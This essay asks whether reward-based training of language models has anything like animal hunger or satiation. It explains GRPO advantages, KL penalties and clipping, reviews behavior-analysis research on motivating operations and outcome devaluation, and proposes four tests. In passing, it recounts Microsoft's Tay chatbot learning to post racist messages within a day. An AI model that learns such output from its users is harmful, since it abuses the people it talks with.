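# Does reward-based training of language models depend on anything like motivational state?

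## The question, and how reward changes a language model

In behavior analysis, the branch of psychology that explains behavior by its consequences, the effect of a reward depends on the learner's condition. A food pellet teaches a hungry rat to press a lever but does little for a rat that has just eaten its fill. The pellet and the lever are identical in both cases, so the difference must come from what happened to the rat before the session.

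The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also train them with rewards. Once a model has learned to predict text, they have it answer questions, score the answers, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is called reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the inspiration for the method to operant conditioning, the study of how consequences shape what animals do, and to the older Law of Effect, the principle that animals tend to repeat actions that have turned out well for them.

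Hunger matters here only for its effect on learning. How much a unit of reward changes a learner depends on how much of that reward the learner has recently had. This effect need not involve food, so something like it might occur when a language model trains on rewards. Whether it does is an empirical question, and asking it properly requires some definitions.

A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent in future. If food pellets don't increase a rat's lever pressing, they are not reinforcers for that rat at that time, even if the experimenter intended them to be. Deprivation means having gone without a reinforcer, and satiation means having had enough of it to weaken its effect.

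Both are motivating operations, which are events or conditions that change how effective a reinforcer is and how often behavior that has earned it occurs now. B. F. Skinner described deprivation and satiation as controlling variables in 1938, and the concept took its present form largely through Jack Michael's papers from 1982 onward. *The Motivating Operations Concept* (Laraway, Snycerski and colleagues, 2014) recounts this history while reviewing and defending the concept. An establishing operation makes a consequence more effective, as food deprivation does for food. An abolishing operation, such as eating a large meal, makes a consequence less effective.

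The two effects in the definition show up at different moments. The value-altering effect is the change in how strongly a consequence affects future behavior, so an experimenter can see it only after the consequence has arrived: in one experiment that Laraway and colleagues describe, rats at lower body weights generally learned to press a lever for food faster than heavier rats did. The behavior-altering effect is immediate. A trained rat that has just eaten presses less in the next session, even if the experimenter has disconnected the food dispenser and no pellet arrives to teach it anything. (Some behavior analysts doubt that this division into two effects is the best way to put it.)

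People easily confuse a motivating operation with a discriminative stimulus, which signals that a reinforcer is available. If a light comes on whenever pressing the lever will produce food, the rat learns to press when the light is on. Hunger makes food worth more to the rat, while the light only signals that food is available. The distinction matters for language models because most of what we can quickly change about a model's situation is text, and text can easily act as a signal of what will score well.

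### From a score to a change in the weights

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The model writes an answer by drawing one token after another from these probabilities, so the weights also determine the probability of each whole answer. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers to a prompt. Training by reward changes the policy in rounds, and a typical round runs as follows.

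1. The trainer takes a prompt, say an arithmetic problem, from a stock of prompts.
2. The model writes several answers to it. Each answer is a rollout, and because the model draws its tokens by chance, the rollouts differ.
3. A scoring function gives every rollout a number, its reward.
4. The algorithm estimates what score to expect on this prompt. The estimate is the baseline.
5. The algorithm subtracts the baseline from each reward. What remains is the rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than expected.
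6. The algorithm changes the weights slightly, so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

Then the next round begins, with other prompts and a slightly different model.

The rule behind the last step is the policy gradient. In its simplest form, for a single rollout y written in response to a prompt x, it is

change in weights = η × A × ∇ log π(y | x)

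Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A is the advantage, and η, the learning rate, is a small constant that the trainer chooses. The reward enters the rule only through A. A positive advantage moves the weights to make the answer more probable, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The size of the step is proportional to the size of the advantage, so an advantage of zero leaves the weights unchanged.

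The size of the gradient term, however, depends on what the model already does. A model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts these scores into probabilities. If the token it drew had probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to that token's raw score is 1 − p. This is 0.5 for a token the model would have chosen half the time and 0.01 for one it would have chosen 99 times in 100. With the same advantage, the rule therefore pushes the raw score of the less certain choice fifty times as hard. In this sense, the effect of a reward already depends on the learner's state, though not on any deprivation.

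The baseline in step 4 is there to reduce noise. If the algorithm used raw rewards of 0 and 1, every rollout that scored 1 would get a push upward, easy problem or hard, and learning would depend heavily on which rollouts happened to come up. Subtracting the expected score leaves the average direction of learning unchanged and makes the individual steps less erratic. Algorithms differ in how they obtain the estimate. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, a standard method from before the era of language models, trains a second network to predict the score. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which came out of the Chinese company DeepSeek, does without the second network and uses the other answers to the same prompt. For the i-th answer in a group,

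A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model answers an arithmetic problem eight times, four of them correctly, and a checking program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. (Software that computes the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight gives +0.94 and −0.94, which makes no important difference.) In this form of training, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so a mistake in the middle of a correct solution becomes more probable along with the rest of it.

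If only one of the eight answers is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +2.65. Even if that answer is word for word the same as before and earns the same reward of 1, the algorithm reinforces it more than two and a half times as strongly because the other seven answers were wrong. Part of this difference comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that only subtracts the mean, which would make the two advantages 0.5 and 0.875. Either way, a reward counts for more when it is scarce within the group. (If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.) This resembles the case of the hungry rat. A rival explanation is that a rare success is surprising, and surprise also affects learning in animals, hungry or not.

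### Where the score comes from

Trainers get their scores in two main ways. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. It is often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A reward model is a second neural network, trained on human preferences, that scores answers when no such program exists, as with a request for a poem. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes preference tuning as teaching taste using a learned judge and verifiable rewards as teaching judgment using a program.

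To build a reward model, a company shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. It then trains the reward model to give preferred answers higher scores. Under the usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the reward model's score. An answer that scores one point higher has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 percent chance. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores and sets no maximum score. A checker that awards 0 or 1 has a maximum that a model can reach.

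The number of prompts used in training varies. According to Lambert, the recipe that led to ChatGPT used about 100,000 prompts with compared answers to train the reward model and roughly another 100,000 for reinforcement learning, while Tülu 3, a later, fully published recipe, used only about 10,000 in its stage with verifiable rewards.

Both kinds of score depend only on the prompt and the answer, not on how much reward the model has already received. A math checker gives the ten-thousandth correct answer the same score of 1 that it gave the first. For the comparison with hunger, this similarity matters more than the differences between the two kinds of score.

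Two further quantities come up constantly in accounts of this training. The first is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's answer probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before the reward training began. The trainer then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the current model's answers of log(current probability / reference probability), and β sets how much the distance costs. Take a toy case with one correct answer worth 1 and one wrong answer worth 0, which the reference model finds equally likely. The best policy under the penalty gives odds of e^(1/β) to 1 in favor of the correct answer. With β at 1 that is a probability of 73 percent, and training comes to rest there although a correct answer still earns its full reward. With β at 0.1 the resting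 point is above 99.99 percent. One might be tempted to call the resting point satiation. But what has grown is the cost of moving further from the reference, and the amount of reward received does not figure in that cost. Trainers who use verifiable rewards often switch the penalty off altogether, Lambert notes.

The second quantity is entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. For a single next token, it is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the candidates. Two equally likely candidates give an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.08 bits. Entropy matters for learning because the algorithm in the example above learns by comparing the eight answers' scores. If a model always writes the same answer, all its rollouts score the same, and the algorithm can't learn from comparing them.

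### Where something like hunger could sit

When a rat eats a pellet, the pellet strengthens whatever the rat did just before. It also makes the rat slightly less hungry, so the next pellet is a little less rewarding. The standard setup for training language models with reward has a counterpart to the first effect but not the second. Lambert lists the absence of transitions from one state to the next as one difference from older reinforcement learning. A model's answer to one prompt ordinarily doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Language models also don't have needs in the ordinary sense. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, a primer for researchers who build novel organisms, defines motivation in terms of what is necessary for or harmful to a system's survival and well-being, and it gives deprivation of some commodity as one way to manipulate motivation. No one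 has identified a commodity that a language model must have to keep going and that its training reward supplies.

A language model has no stomach, but a condition with the same effects as hunger might still arise elsewhere in the training process, and there are four places to look for it.

A model's weights carry over from one round of training to the next, and they plainly affect how much it gains from reward. According to *Behavior Injection*, reinforcement learning greatly improves some language models, while others level off or even get worse. The paper traces the difference to how informative a model's success rate on its rollouts is, and to how strongly training on some examples affects performance on others. The weights are therefore a prior condition that changes what reward accomplishes. But this seems closer to a difference in schooling than in appetite, because it reflects what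 the model has learned to do, and nobody would expect it to pass after a day without reward.

The prompt is a more tempting candidate because it can change from one moment to the next. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple "Motivation" Can Enhance Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models*, put a description of the reward into the prompt during training. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports what happens when a task begins with a line of encouragement or discouragement, without any training. Behavior analysis offers some precedent for treating words this way. Laraway and colleagues mention several authors who hold that verbal statements, including rules, can serve as learned motivating operations in people, but add that it remains unclear how well such statements fit the existing categories. Prompts raise the same difficulty as the light over the lever, because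 a description of the reward may make the reward more effective or may only signal which answers will earn it.

A designer could also make the reward function mimic hunger, so that a reward shrinks as the agent collects more of it and recovers with time. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) does this with simple agents in small grid worlds, though not with language models. The comparison with animals is awkward, because an experimenter who gives a rat smaller pellets as a session goes on changes the food rather than the rat. Whether a reward function that tracks past rewards belongs to the agent or its surroundings depends partly on where one draws the boundary, which is much clearer for a living animal.

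That leaves the training algorithm, which can amplify or shrink a reward's effect on the weights. GRPO does this by subtracting a baseline, dividing by the standard deviation, and clipping, a safeguard it took from PPO. Trainers often take several small steps on the same batch of rollouts. After each step, the algorithm compares an answer's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that produced it. Once a well-scored answer has become, say, 20 percent more probable, the algorithm stops reinforcing it. This cutoff depends on how far the answer's probability has shifted, not on how much reward has come in, and the comparison starts afresh with the next batch. Clipping therefore resembles satiation only in that a reward that was changing the model stops changing it. If the trainer takes only one step per batch, clipping has no effect. Many optimizers, the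 routines that carry out the weight changes, also keep a running average of past gradients and scale each step by it, so recent history has some influence on step size. But that average combines gradients from every source, which makes it a poor match for a condition as specific as hunger.

### What behavior analysts have written about machine learning

Reward-based training borrows vocabulary from behavior analysis, but behavior analysts who write about machines have seldom discussed how engineers train language models. In *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior*, Lanovaz (2022) proposes a new branch of the field, machine behavior analysis, to study how machines interact with their surroundings. The paper's cautionary example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that surprised its engineers by learning to post racist messages within 24 hours of its release on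 Twitter. Lanovaz suggests regarding algorithms as species and recommends experiments on individual machines. For example, an experimenter might keep a neutral face for a time while saying a made-up word to a chatbot, then start smiling whenever it responds within two seconds, and observe how its responses change.

Lanovaz keeps terms such as "reinforcer" for machines because they describe how surroundings influence behavior and make no claim about the mechanism inside. By the same reasoning, we can ask whether a language model is subject to motivating operations without supposing that it feels anything. Lanovaz would also leave the machine's internal state to engineers, much as behavior analysts leave the brain to physiologists. This seems less helpful for language models, because a trainer can save a copy of a model, reward it under one condition, restore the copy, and reward it again under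 another. This can't be done with a rat, and disciplinary boundaries seem a poor reason to give up the advantage. Lanovaz analyzes a machine's behavior in terms of antecedent, behavior and consequence, the three terms behavior analysts use for animals. The closest the proposal comes to a motivational term is the remark that changes a machine makes in its surroundings may later act on it as "setting events", an older expression for background conditions.

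Some of the work Lanovaz reviews shows that artificial learners can reproduce regularities from the animal laboratory. In a simulation by McDowell, a digital organism earned rewards at irregular intervals, and its response rate followed the same hyperbolic curve that describes response rates in living organisms. But the organism learned by an evolutionary algorithm, which selects among competing behaviors and does not use a policy gradient, so we can infer little about language models from the result.

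Other researchers have worked in the opposite direction, applying methods from artificial intelligence to the study of people. In *Predicting the Next Response*, Cox and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what each of six participants would do next. Their most accurate method used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how rewarding each response is in each context and updates the estimate after every outcome. It predicted an average of 95 percent of responses (range 90 to 99 percent). They also built twelve artificial organisms per participant, which varied in the information they received and in whether wrong predictions were punished. The best of these averaged 89 percent, but without punishment accuracy fell to between 47 and 54 percent, regardless of the information received. The article makes a good case that the two fields can help each other, but it studies human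 choice and doesn't examine how language models are trained.

The work closest to this question is probably *Machine Psychology*, a 2024 article that applies operant conditioning to NARS, an artificial reasoning system. Its account of conditioning adds the establishing operation as a fourth term to the usual three, with food deprivation as the example. However, NARS is logic-based and does not learn the way a language model does. The blogs of the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI) have posts on the ethics of using AI in therapy, on authorship, and on whether only behaviorism can make sense of autonomous machines.

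No published study appears to have applied the concept of motivating operations to the reward training of a language model. The existing evidence comes from experiments by machine-learning researchers who had other goals, such as speeding up training or preventing cheating, and who had no reason to separate the effects that a behavior analyst would want to separate.

### Four tests

The standard of comparison therefore has to be the concept of motivational state as it applies to animals. A process in language model training resembles deprivation and satiation to the extent that it passes four tests.

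1. **Effect.** The same reward for the same answer changes the model by different amounts depending on a prior condition.
2. **Supply.** That condition comes from too little or too much of that reward, and it reverses when the supply changes.
3. **Behavior.** The condition also changes, before any further training, how often the model does what earned that reward.
4. **Expectation.** How expected the reward was does not explain the effect.

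The effect test corresponds to the value-altering effect. The correct answer that got an advantage of +1 in one group and +2.65 in another passes it, and so does the token whose probability was 0.5 rather than 0.99. Almost any learning system whose updates depend on its present state will pass it somewhere, so passing this test alone is weak evidence for anything like motivation.

The supply test distinguishes hunger-like conditions from other motivating operations. A rat that has lost interest in food after a meal regains it after some hours without food, and it need not forget anything for this to happen. The corresponding finding in a language model would be that a large amount of some reward weakens that reward's effect, and that withholding the reward for a while restores the effect. Laraway and colleagues also count painful stimulation, certain drugs and hormonal changes as motivating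 operations, and some learned motivating operations seem to involve neither deprivation nor satiation. A condition could therefore fail the supply test and still be a motivating operation, though not one like hunger.

The behavior test corresponds to the behavior-altering effect, and it is simpler to run on a model than on a rat. Experimenters look for this effect in animals during extinction, when reward has stopped, because each new reward would otherwise strengthen the behavior during the measurement. With a model, they can freeze the weights, sample answers under both conditions, and count how many are of the kind that used to earn the reward. Much of what makes the advantage formula look motivational will probably fail this test, because the baseline is applied after the model has written its answers and so cannot affect how it wrote them. Prompts can affect how the model writes its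 answers, so they need a further check that they don't just signal which answers will score.

The expectation test guards against mistaking an effect of surprise for an effect of motivation. Animals learn less from a reward that they fully expected, and the difference between the reward received and the reward expected is usually called prediction error. Many accounts treat hunger as a separate influence on learning. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a theoretical article on therapy for autism, treats prediction and the value of the outcome as separate factors that are multiplied together in the learning update. On such a scheme, a rat could learn little from a food pellet either because it was sated or because it expected the pellet, and the amount of learning alone would not show which.

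The effects of expectation are especially easy to confuse with those of motivational state in GRPO, because the group's mean reward estimates the expected reward, and the advantage is in effect a prediction error on a different scale. When a reward has a larger effect because the model seldom earns it, expectation is the first explanation to rule out. One test would be to train two copies of a model on a problem they solve equally often, where the copies have previously received very different amounts of reward. Their correct answers would then get the same advantage on average. If the reward still changed one copy more than the other, and the gap closed once the amounts of reward were evened out, expectation could not be the reason.

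## Food deprivation in animals

The four tests are modeled on hunger, so hunger should pass them easily, and it mostly does. But the evidence that hunger changes learning, and not just a trained animal's current behavior, is weaker than the definition of a motivating operation suggests.

### From drive to motivating operation

In a demonstration reported in 1938, Skinner fed varying amounts to an animal that had gone 24 hours without food, just before a session in which he recorded how fast it responded. The more it had eaten, the more slowly it responded. Whelan and Barnes-Holmes (2010), in *Consequence Valuing as Operation and Process*, stress that neither the reward arrangement nor the signals in the chamber had changed.

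Many psychologists of the time explained such results by drive, an inner tension that pushes an animal to act until the tension is gone. Skinner used the word too, but Miguel (2013), in *Jack Michael's Motivation*, notes that for him it only summarized how feeding and fasting relate to a group of behaviors that rise and fall together. By 1953 Skinner had several objections to treating drive as an inner tension. Hunger pangs can't be what makes us eat, since we usually start a meal before they begin and keep eating long after the first mouthfuls have stopped them. Saying that a man drinks because he is thirsty explains nothing if the drinking is our only evidence of the thirst. An experimenter also can't change an animal's hunger directly. Laboratories often keep animals at a fixed percentage of their well-fed weight, but they do so by controlling the food.

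Skinner was also strict about what counts as a deprivation. A man who hails a taxi to a restaurant has been deprived of food, not taxis. Money, attention and approval are harder cases because they are tied to so many other things. To show that someone can be deprived of affection itself, Skinner argued, one would have to supply plenty of affection without the other comforts that usually come with it, and see whether the person then sought it less. He doubted that anyone had such evidence, and observed that a miser never gets enough money. So a reinforcer can be powerful without satiating, and a training reward that never lost its effect would not be unusual in that respect.

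Two other psychologists, Keller and Schoenfeld, had introduced the term "establishing operation" in 1950. The subject then disappeared from most textbooks until Jack Michael revived the term in 1982. He expanded the account in 1993 and corrected some misreadings in 2000. His establishing operations included events that made a reinforcer less effective, so even a large meal counted as an establishing operation for food, which was an awkward use of the word "establishing". In 2003 Laraway, Snycerski, Michael and Poling made "motivating operation" the general term and renamed its two effects.

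| Michael's term | Term from 2003 | Example with food |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing operation | Motivating operation (establishing or abolishing) | A fast, or a large meal |
| Reinforcer-establishing effect | Value-altering effect | A pellet strengthens lever pressing more after a fast |
| Evocative effect | Behavior-altering effect | A trained rat presses more after a fast, before any pellet arrives |

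### Signals and conditions

In 1982, Michael mainly wanted to stop his colleagues from treating everything that precedes behavior as a signal. A light that comes on when food is available is a signal, whereas a fast makes food more rewarding.

Motivating conditions can be things an animal sees or hears as well as states of its body, and the same object can be a motivating condition for one behavior and a signal for another. Michael's best-known example, which Miguel retells, shows both. An electrician finds a slotted screw and asks an assistant for a screwdriver. The screw makes a screwdriver worth asking for, but it doesn't signal that one is available, because the assistant has the screwdriver whether or not there is a screw to remove. Once the electrician has the screwdriver, the screw is a signal for turning it, because turning it accomplishes nothing where there is no screw. A sentence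 in a prompt might also play both roles.

Michael also applied this reasoning to pain, with less success. He argued that an electric shock can't signal that relief is available, because relief is not a reinforcer when there is no shock. He concluded that the shock is an establishing operation that makes its own removal reinforcing. Edwards and Poling (2020) reject this in *Motivating Operations and Negative Reinforcement* (negative reinforcement is strengthening behavior by taking something away). They say that a shock has to be on before it can go off as a matter of logic, and compare Michael to an engineer who wants special terminology for the fact that a building must go up before it can fall down.

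Edwards and Poling think the concept of a motivating operation should explain why the same change is welcome at one time and unwelcome at another. A person with a headache turns off a friend's loud stereo and is relieved by the silence. Without the headache, the same person might have been sorry to lose the music. The motivating operation is therefore the headache, not the music. Michael partly conceded the point in 1993. He agreed with a commentator named Hesse that the idea of a stimulus establishing its own removal was "an apparent redundancy in terms", but he put off a fuller treatment. Edwards and Poling found no sign that he ever returned to it.

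Their criticism seems right, and it applies to any reward with a maximum. A score can rise only if it is below its maximum, but that isn't the same as the model having an appetite.

### Learning or performance?

In the same 1993 journal issue as Michael's paper, Cherpas raised another objection in *Do Establishing Operations Alter Reinforcement Effectiveness?*, that deprivation might only evoke behavior without changing the effect of reinforcement. On this view, hunger makes a rat press more, but each pellet strengthens pressing no more than it would in a rat that had eaten recently. Cherpas found the two-effect definition compelling but asked how an experiment could demonstrate the effect on reinforcement.

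An ordinary training session can't show whether hunger affects how much a rat learns or only how it performs. A hungry rat presses faster, so it earns more pellets, and it is still hungry when the experimenter measures its pressing. The faster learning of lighter rats is uncertain for the same reason, unless the experimenter brings all the rats to the same weight before measuring what they learned.

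Experimenters can separate hunger's effect on learning from its effect on current behavior by varying hunger during training and holding it constant during the test. They train one group of rats after a long fast and another after a short one, with the same number of rewarded lever presses. Then they make both groups equally hungry, stop delivering food, and count presses until the rats stop pressing. If hunger made each pellet more effective during training, the rats that trained after the long fast should press more. If hunger affects only current behavior, the groups should press about equally.

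In 1953, Skinner reported that animals trained at different levels of food deprivation gave about the same number of responses when he tested them at the same level, which surprised him. When he trained animals at one level and tested them at several, the hungrier ones responded more. He concluded that deprivation has its effect during extinction, when responses no longer bring food, and not during conditioning. If this holds generally, then contrary to the usual view, a hungry rat would learn about as much from a food pellet as a less hungry one, and the two would differ in what they did afterward.

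Language models look like nearly the reverse case, with the effect test easy to pass and the behavior test hard.

Michael defended the two effects in papers from 1997 (with Hixson and Clark) and 2000, which Whelan and Barnes-Holmes quote at length. He argued that a food-deprived animal does what has brought it food, not what has brought it warmth, and does so before any food arrives, so contact with an improved reinforcer can't be the cause of the behavior. He held that the two effects occur "simultaneously and independently", and wanted to measure the evocative effect by the initial rate of responding or by the total number of responses during extinction.

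All this is sound, but it does little to answer Cherpas. It establishes the effect on current behavior, which Cherpas had not questioned, and assumes the effect on reinforcement.

Other critics think that even the effect on current behavior is badly described. Whelan and Barnes-Holmes object that Michael's measure is not free of signals, because pressing has been rewarded in that chamber before. Edwards, Lotfizadeh and Poling (2019), in *Motivating Operations and Stimulus Control*, go further and propose dropping the division into two effects. They argue that hunger makes an animal more responsive to signals that have accompanied food, and that the signals present at the time determine which response appears. On their account, hunger does not directly raise the frequency of every behavior that has produced food.

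One cited experiment used morphine as the signal. Rats earned food by pressing one lever after an injection of 10 milligrams of morphine per kilogram of body weight and another lever after an injection of salt water. The experimenters later tested them on smaller doses, sometimes after feeding them. At the smallest dose, 2.5 milligrams, no rat pressed the morphine lever, whether or not it had just eaten. When the signal was too weak, hunger did not make the rats press a lever that had often earned them food.

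The behavior test should therefore use the kinds of prompts on which the model used to earn its reward. Unchanged answers on unrelated prompts are not evidence against a motivational effect, since hunger might not change a rat's behavior in situations unrelated to food either.

### Changing the value of food after training

Psychologists outside behavior analysis approached the same problem with a procedure called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to work for a food, then reduce the food's value without giving the animal a chance to work for it. They then test the animal without food, so it can't learn during the test that its work now leads to something worse. If it works less anyway, it must have learned which food the work produces, and the food's current value must affect what it does.

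*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first demonstration, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. For some rats, Adams and Dickinson then paired eating the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes illness. Other rats received the pellets and the injections at unrelated times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets. In a test with no pellets, they also pressed the lever less than the other group.

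An aversion caused by illness differs from satiety because it comes from one bad experience with a food, not from having eaten enough of it, and it doesn't go away when the rat next misses a meal. A 1995 experiment by Balleine, Garner, Gonzalez and Dickinson came closer to ordinary hunger. Their rats had to perform two actions, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get a food pellet. After eating their fill of their everyday food, the rats performed the second action less but the first as much as before. They cut back on the first action only if they had previously eaten some of the pellets while sated.

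A rat may need to experience a food in a new motivational state before that state affects how hard it works for the food. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. It also applies when the new state raises the food's value. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a forum post that retells one of their studies, reports that rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially satisfying in that state. Without that experience, they behaved as if they didn't know it.

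Balleine and colleagues tested whether the position of an action matters in the same way when illness lowers the reward's value. In their first experiment, 16 thirsty rats learned a sequence of two actions for water. Half pressed a lever and then pulled a chain, and the other half did the reverse. In a single 30-minute session, the sequence then earned sugar water instead. Eight rats were made ill with lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, a delay that had not reduced the sugar's value in previous work. The two groups had responded at almost the same rates during the sugar session, at 5.8 and 5.5 responses per minute on the first action and 6.9 and 6.5 on the second.

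The next day, all the rats had half an hour with the lever and chain but no reward. Those injected immediately performed the second action much less than those injected late, but the two groups did not detectably differ on the first action. Two days after that test, the sequence earned sugar water again, and the rats injected immediately soon cut back on both actions.

The second experiment isolated the effect of tasting the sugar again. All 16 rats received the injection right after the sugar session. The following day, with the levers and chains removed, half got 30 small servings of sugar water and the other half got plain water. In the test without reward, the rats that had tasted the sugar again did less of the first action than the others. The second action did not differ between the groups. So the illness alone was enough to reduce the second action, which came just before the reward,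 while the first action changed only after the rats had found out how the sugar now tasted to them.

Rescorla found that this experience was not necessary. He trained hungry rats to earn food pellets with one action and sugar solution with another, then paired one of the two rewards with illness a single time. The rats performed the corresponding action less, without having tasted the reward again. Balleine and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the different results. In their own earlier studies, the rats had to push open a panel to reach the food, so pressing the lever was an early step in a sequence. Rescorla's rats did not have to open a panel, so the action he measured was the last step before the reward.

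Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, propose that the last step differs because hunger and thirst control action through two processes. One works through cues that the animal associates with the food, which are strongest close to it. The other governs the earlier steps and depends on the value that the animal has learned from experience. An experiment on salt fits this division. Rats learned that a stick that came out of the wall was accompanied by a spray of very salty water. An injection then gave them an appetite for salt, and when the stick next appeared, without any spray, they went straight to it and gnawed it. They did this without having tasted salt in their new state, but they were responding to a cue for salt, not performing an action they had learned in order to get it.

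These results complicate the behavior test because, in rats, a test made right after the change of state would miss the effect of satiety on the first action in the sequence. If a frozen model shows no change, it would be worth giving the model a little of the reward under the new condition, then testing it again and comparing it with a copy that received the same amount under the old condition.

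### Hunger and surprise

Tasting a food in a new state can also be surprising, which brings in the other explanation for why a reward teaches more at some times than at others. The simplest prediction-error rule is

change = learning rate × (received − expected)

The change is in what the animal expects to get the next time. Take a learning rate of 0.2, and say that a meal is worth 10 to a hungry rat and 2 to one that has nearly had its fill. (The figures are invented.)

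| Rat | Received | Expected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, expects nothing | 10 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Hungry, fully expects the meal | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Nearly sated, expects nothing | 2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Nearly sated, expects what the meal was worth when hungry | 2 | 10 | −1.6 |

A hungry rat's first meal raises its expectation of reward from 0 to 2. The second adds 1.6 and the third 1.28. After twenty meals the expectation is about 9.9, and the next meal adds only about 0.02. If the experimenter makes the rat fast before every session, it is as hungry in the last session as in the first. It still works hard for the meal and eats it, but learns almost nothing from it.

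A rat that has learned to expect its meal will still work harder for food than a sated rat would. Fasting can make the sated rat learn from the meal again, but another fast of the usual length won't do this for the rat that expects its meal. That rat will learn from the meal again only if it is better or worse than expected.

Hunger and surprise are harder to separate when the rat's state changes. Suppose that two rats have both learned to expect a meal worth 2, and the experimenter then makes one of them fast. Hunger raises the value of that rat's next meal to 10, so its expectation rises by 1.6, while the other rat receives the 2 it expected and learns nothing. Both rats started with the same expectation and ate the same food, so the difference in learning is due to hunger, which works by making the meal better than expected. As the fasting rat's expectation catches up, it learns less from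 each meal, although it is still just as hungry. An experimenter looking for an effect of deprivation on learning must therefore both match the rats' expectations beforehand and measure learning over the first few rewards.

The calculation also assumes that hunger affects the value of the meal at the moment of learning, which is one side of the dispute that Cherpas opened. If so, rats trained while very hungry should learn to expect more from pressing, and should later press more than rats trained while less hungry, even when both groups are equally hungry. Skinner found no such difference. Perhaps a rat learns only how reliably pressing brings food, in steps of the same size whether it is hungry or not, and its hunger during the test determines how hard it will work for that food. This would also explain why making a food less valuable after training can reduce behavior that no longer earns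 anything. But this explanation requires the animal to have learned which outcome its action produces. The policy-gradient rule doesn't require a language model to learn this, since the rule stores no record of the reward.

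## Rewarding answers to problems the model already solves

The closest thing to satiation in the reward training of language models occurs when a model gets very good at a problem. For eight answers to an arithmetic problem, as in the earlier example, GRPO assigns these advantages:

| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
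| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 in every row, but it has less effect when more of the other answers are also correct, and none when all eight are. Researchers call this reward saturation, and many extend the term to problems that a model solves nearly every time. A behavior analyst who saw only the middle column might reasonably think it recorded an animal becoming full as it ate.

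### Why the update shrinks

Let p be the probability that the model solves the problem. To keep the algebra short, suppose there are only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, so that a single number in the model, the log-odds of the right answer, determines p. Under the policy gradient rule, a right answer pushes the log-odds by its advantage times (1 − p), and a wrong answer pushes them by its advantage times −p. With raw rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the average push is

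p × 1 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 × (−p) = p(1 − p)

If the algorithm first subtracts a baseline b from both rewards, the average is

p × (1 − b) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−b) × (−p) = p(1 − p)

and b has dropped out. The factor p is how often the reward arrives, and 1 − p is how much room the right answer still has to become more probable.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For scores of 0 and 1 this is √(p(1 − p)), so the average push becomes √(p(1 − p)) too. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, derive the same factor for real models, which have many possible right and wrong answers. There it multiplies the difference between the change that favors correct answers and the change that favors wrong ones.

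| Success rate p | p(1 − p) | √(p(1 − p)) | Average push with groups of eight | Groups of eight that are all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.026 | 92% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The fourth column falls faster than the third because GRPO estimates the success rate from eight answers. At a true rate of 99 percent, more than nine in ten groups of eight contain no wrong answer and contribute nothing.

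At p = 1 the average push is zero even without a baseline. This may seem odd, since every answer then gets its full reward of 1 and the rule makes every sampled answer more probable. But the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. In symbols, the average push when every answer has an advantage of 1 is

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

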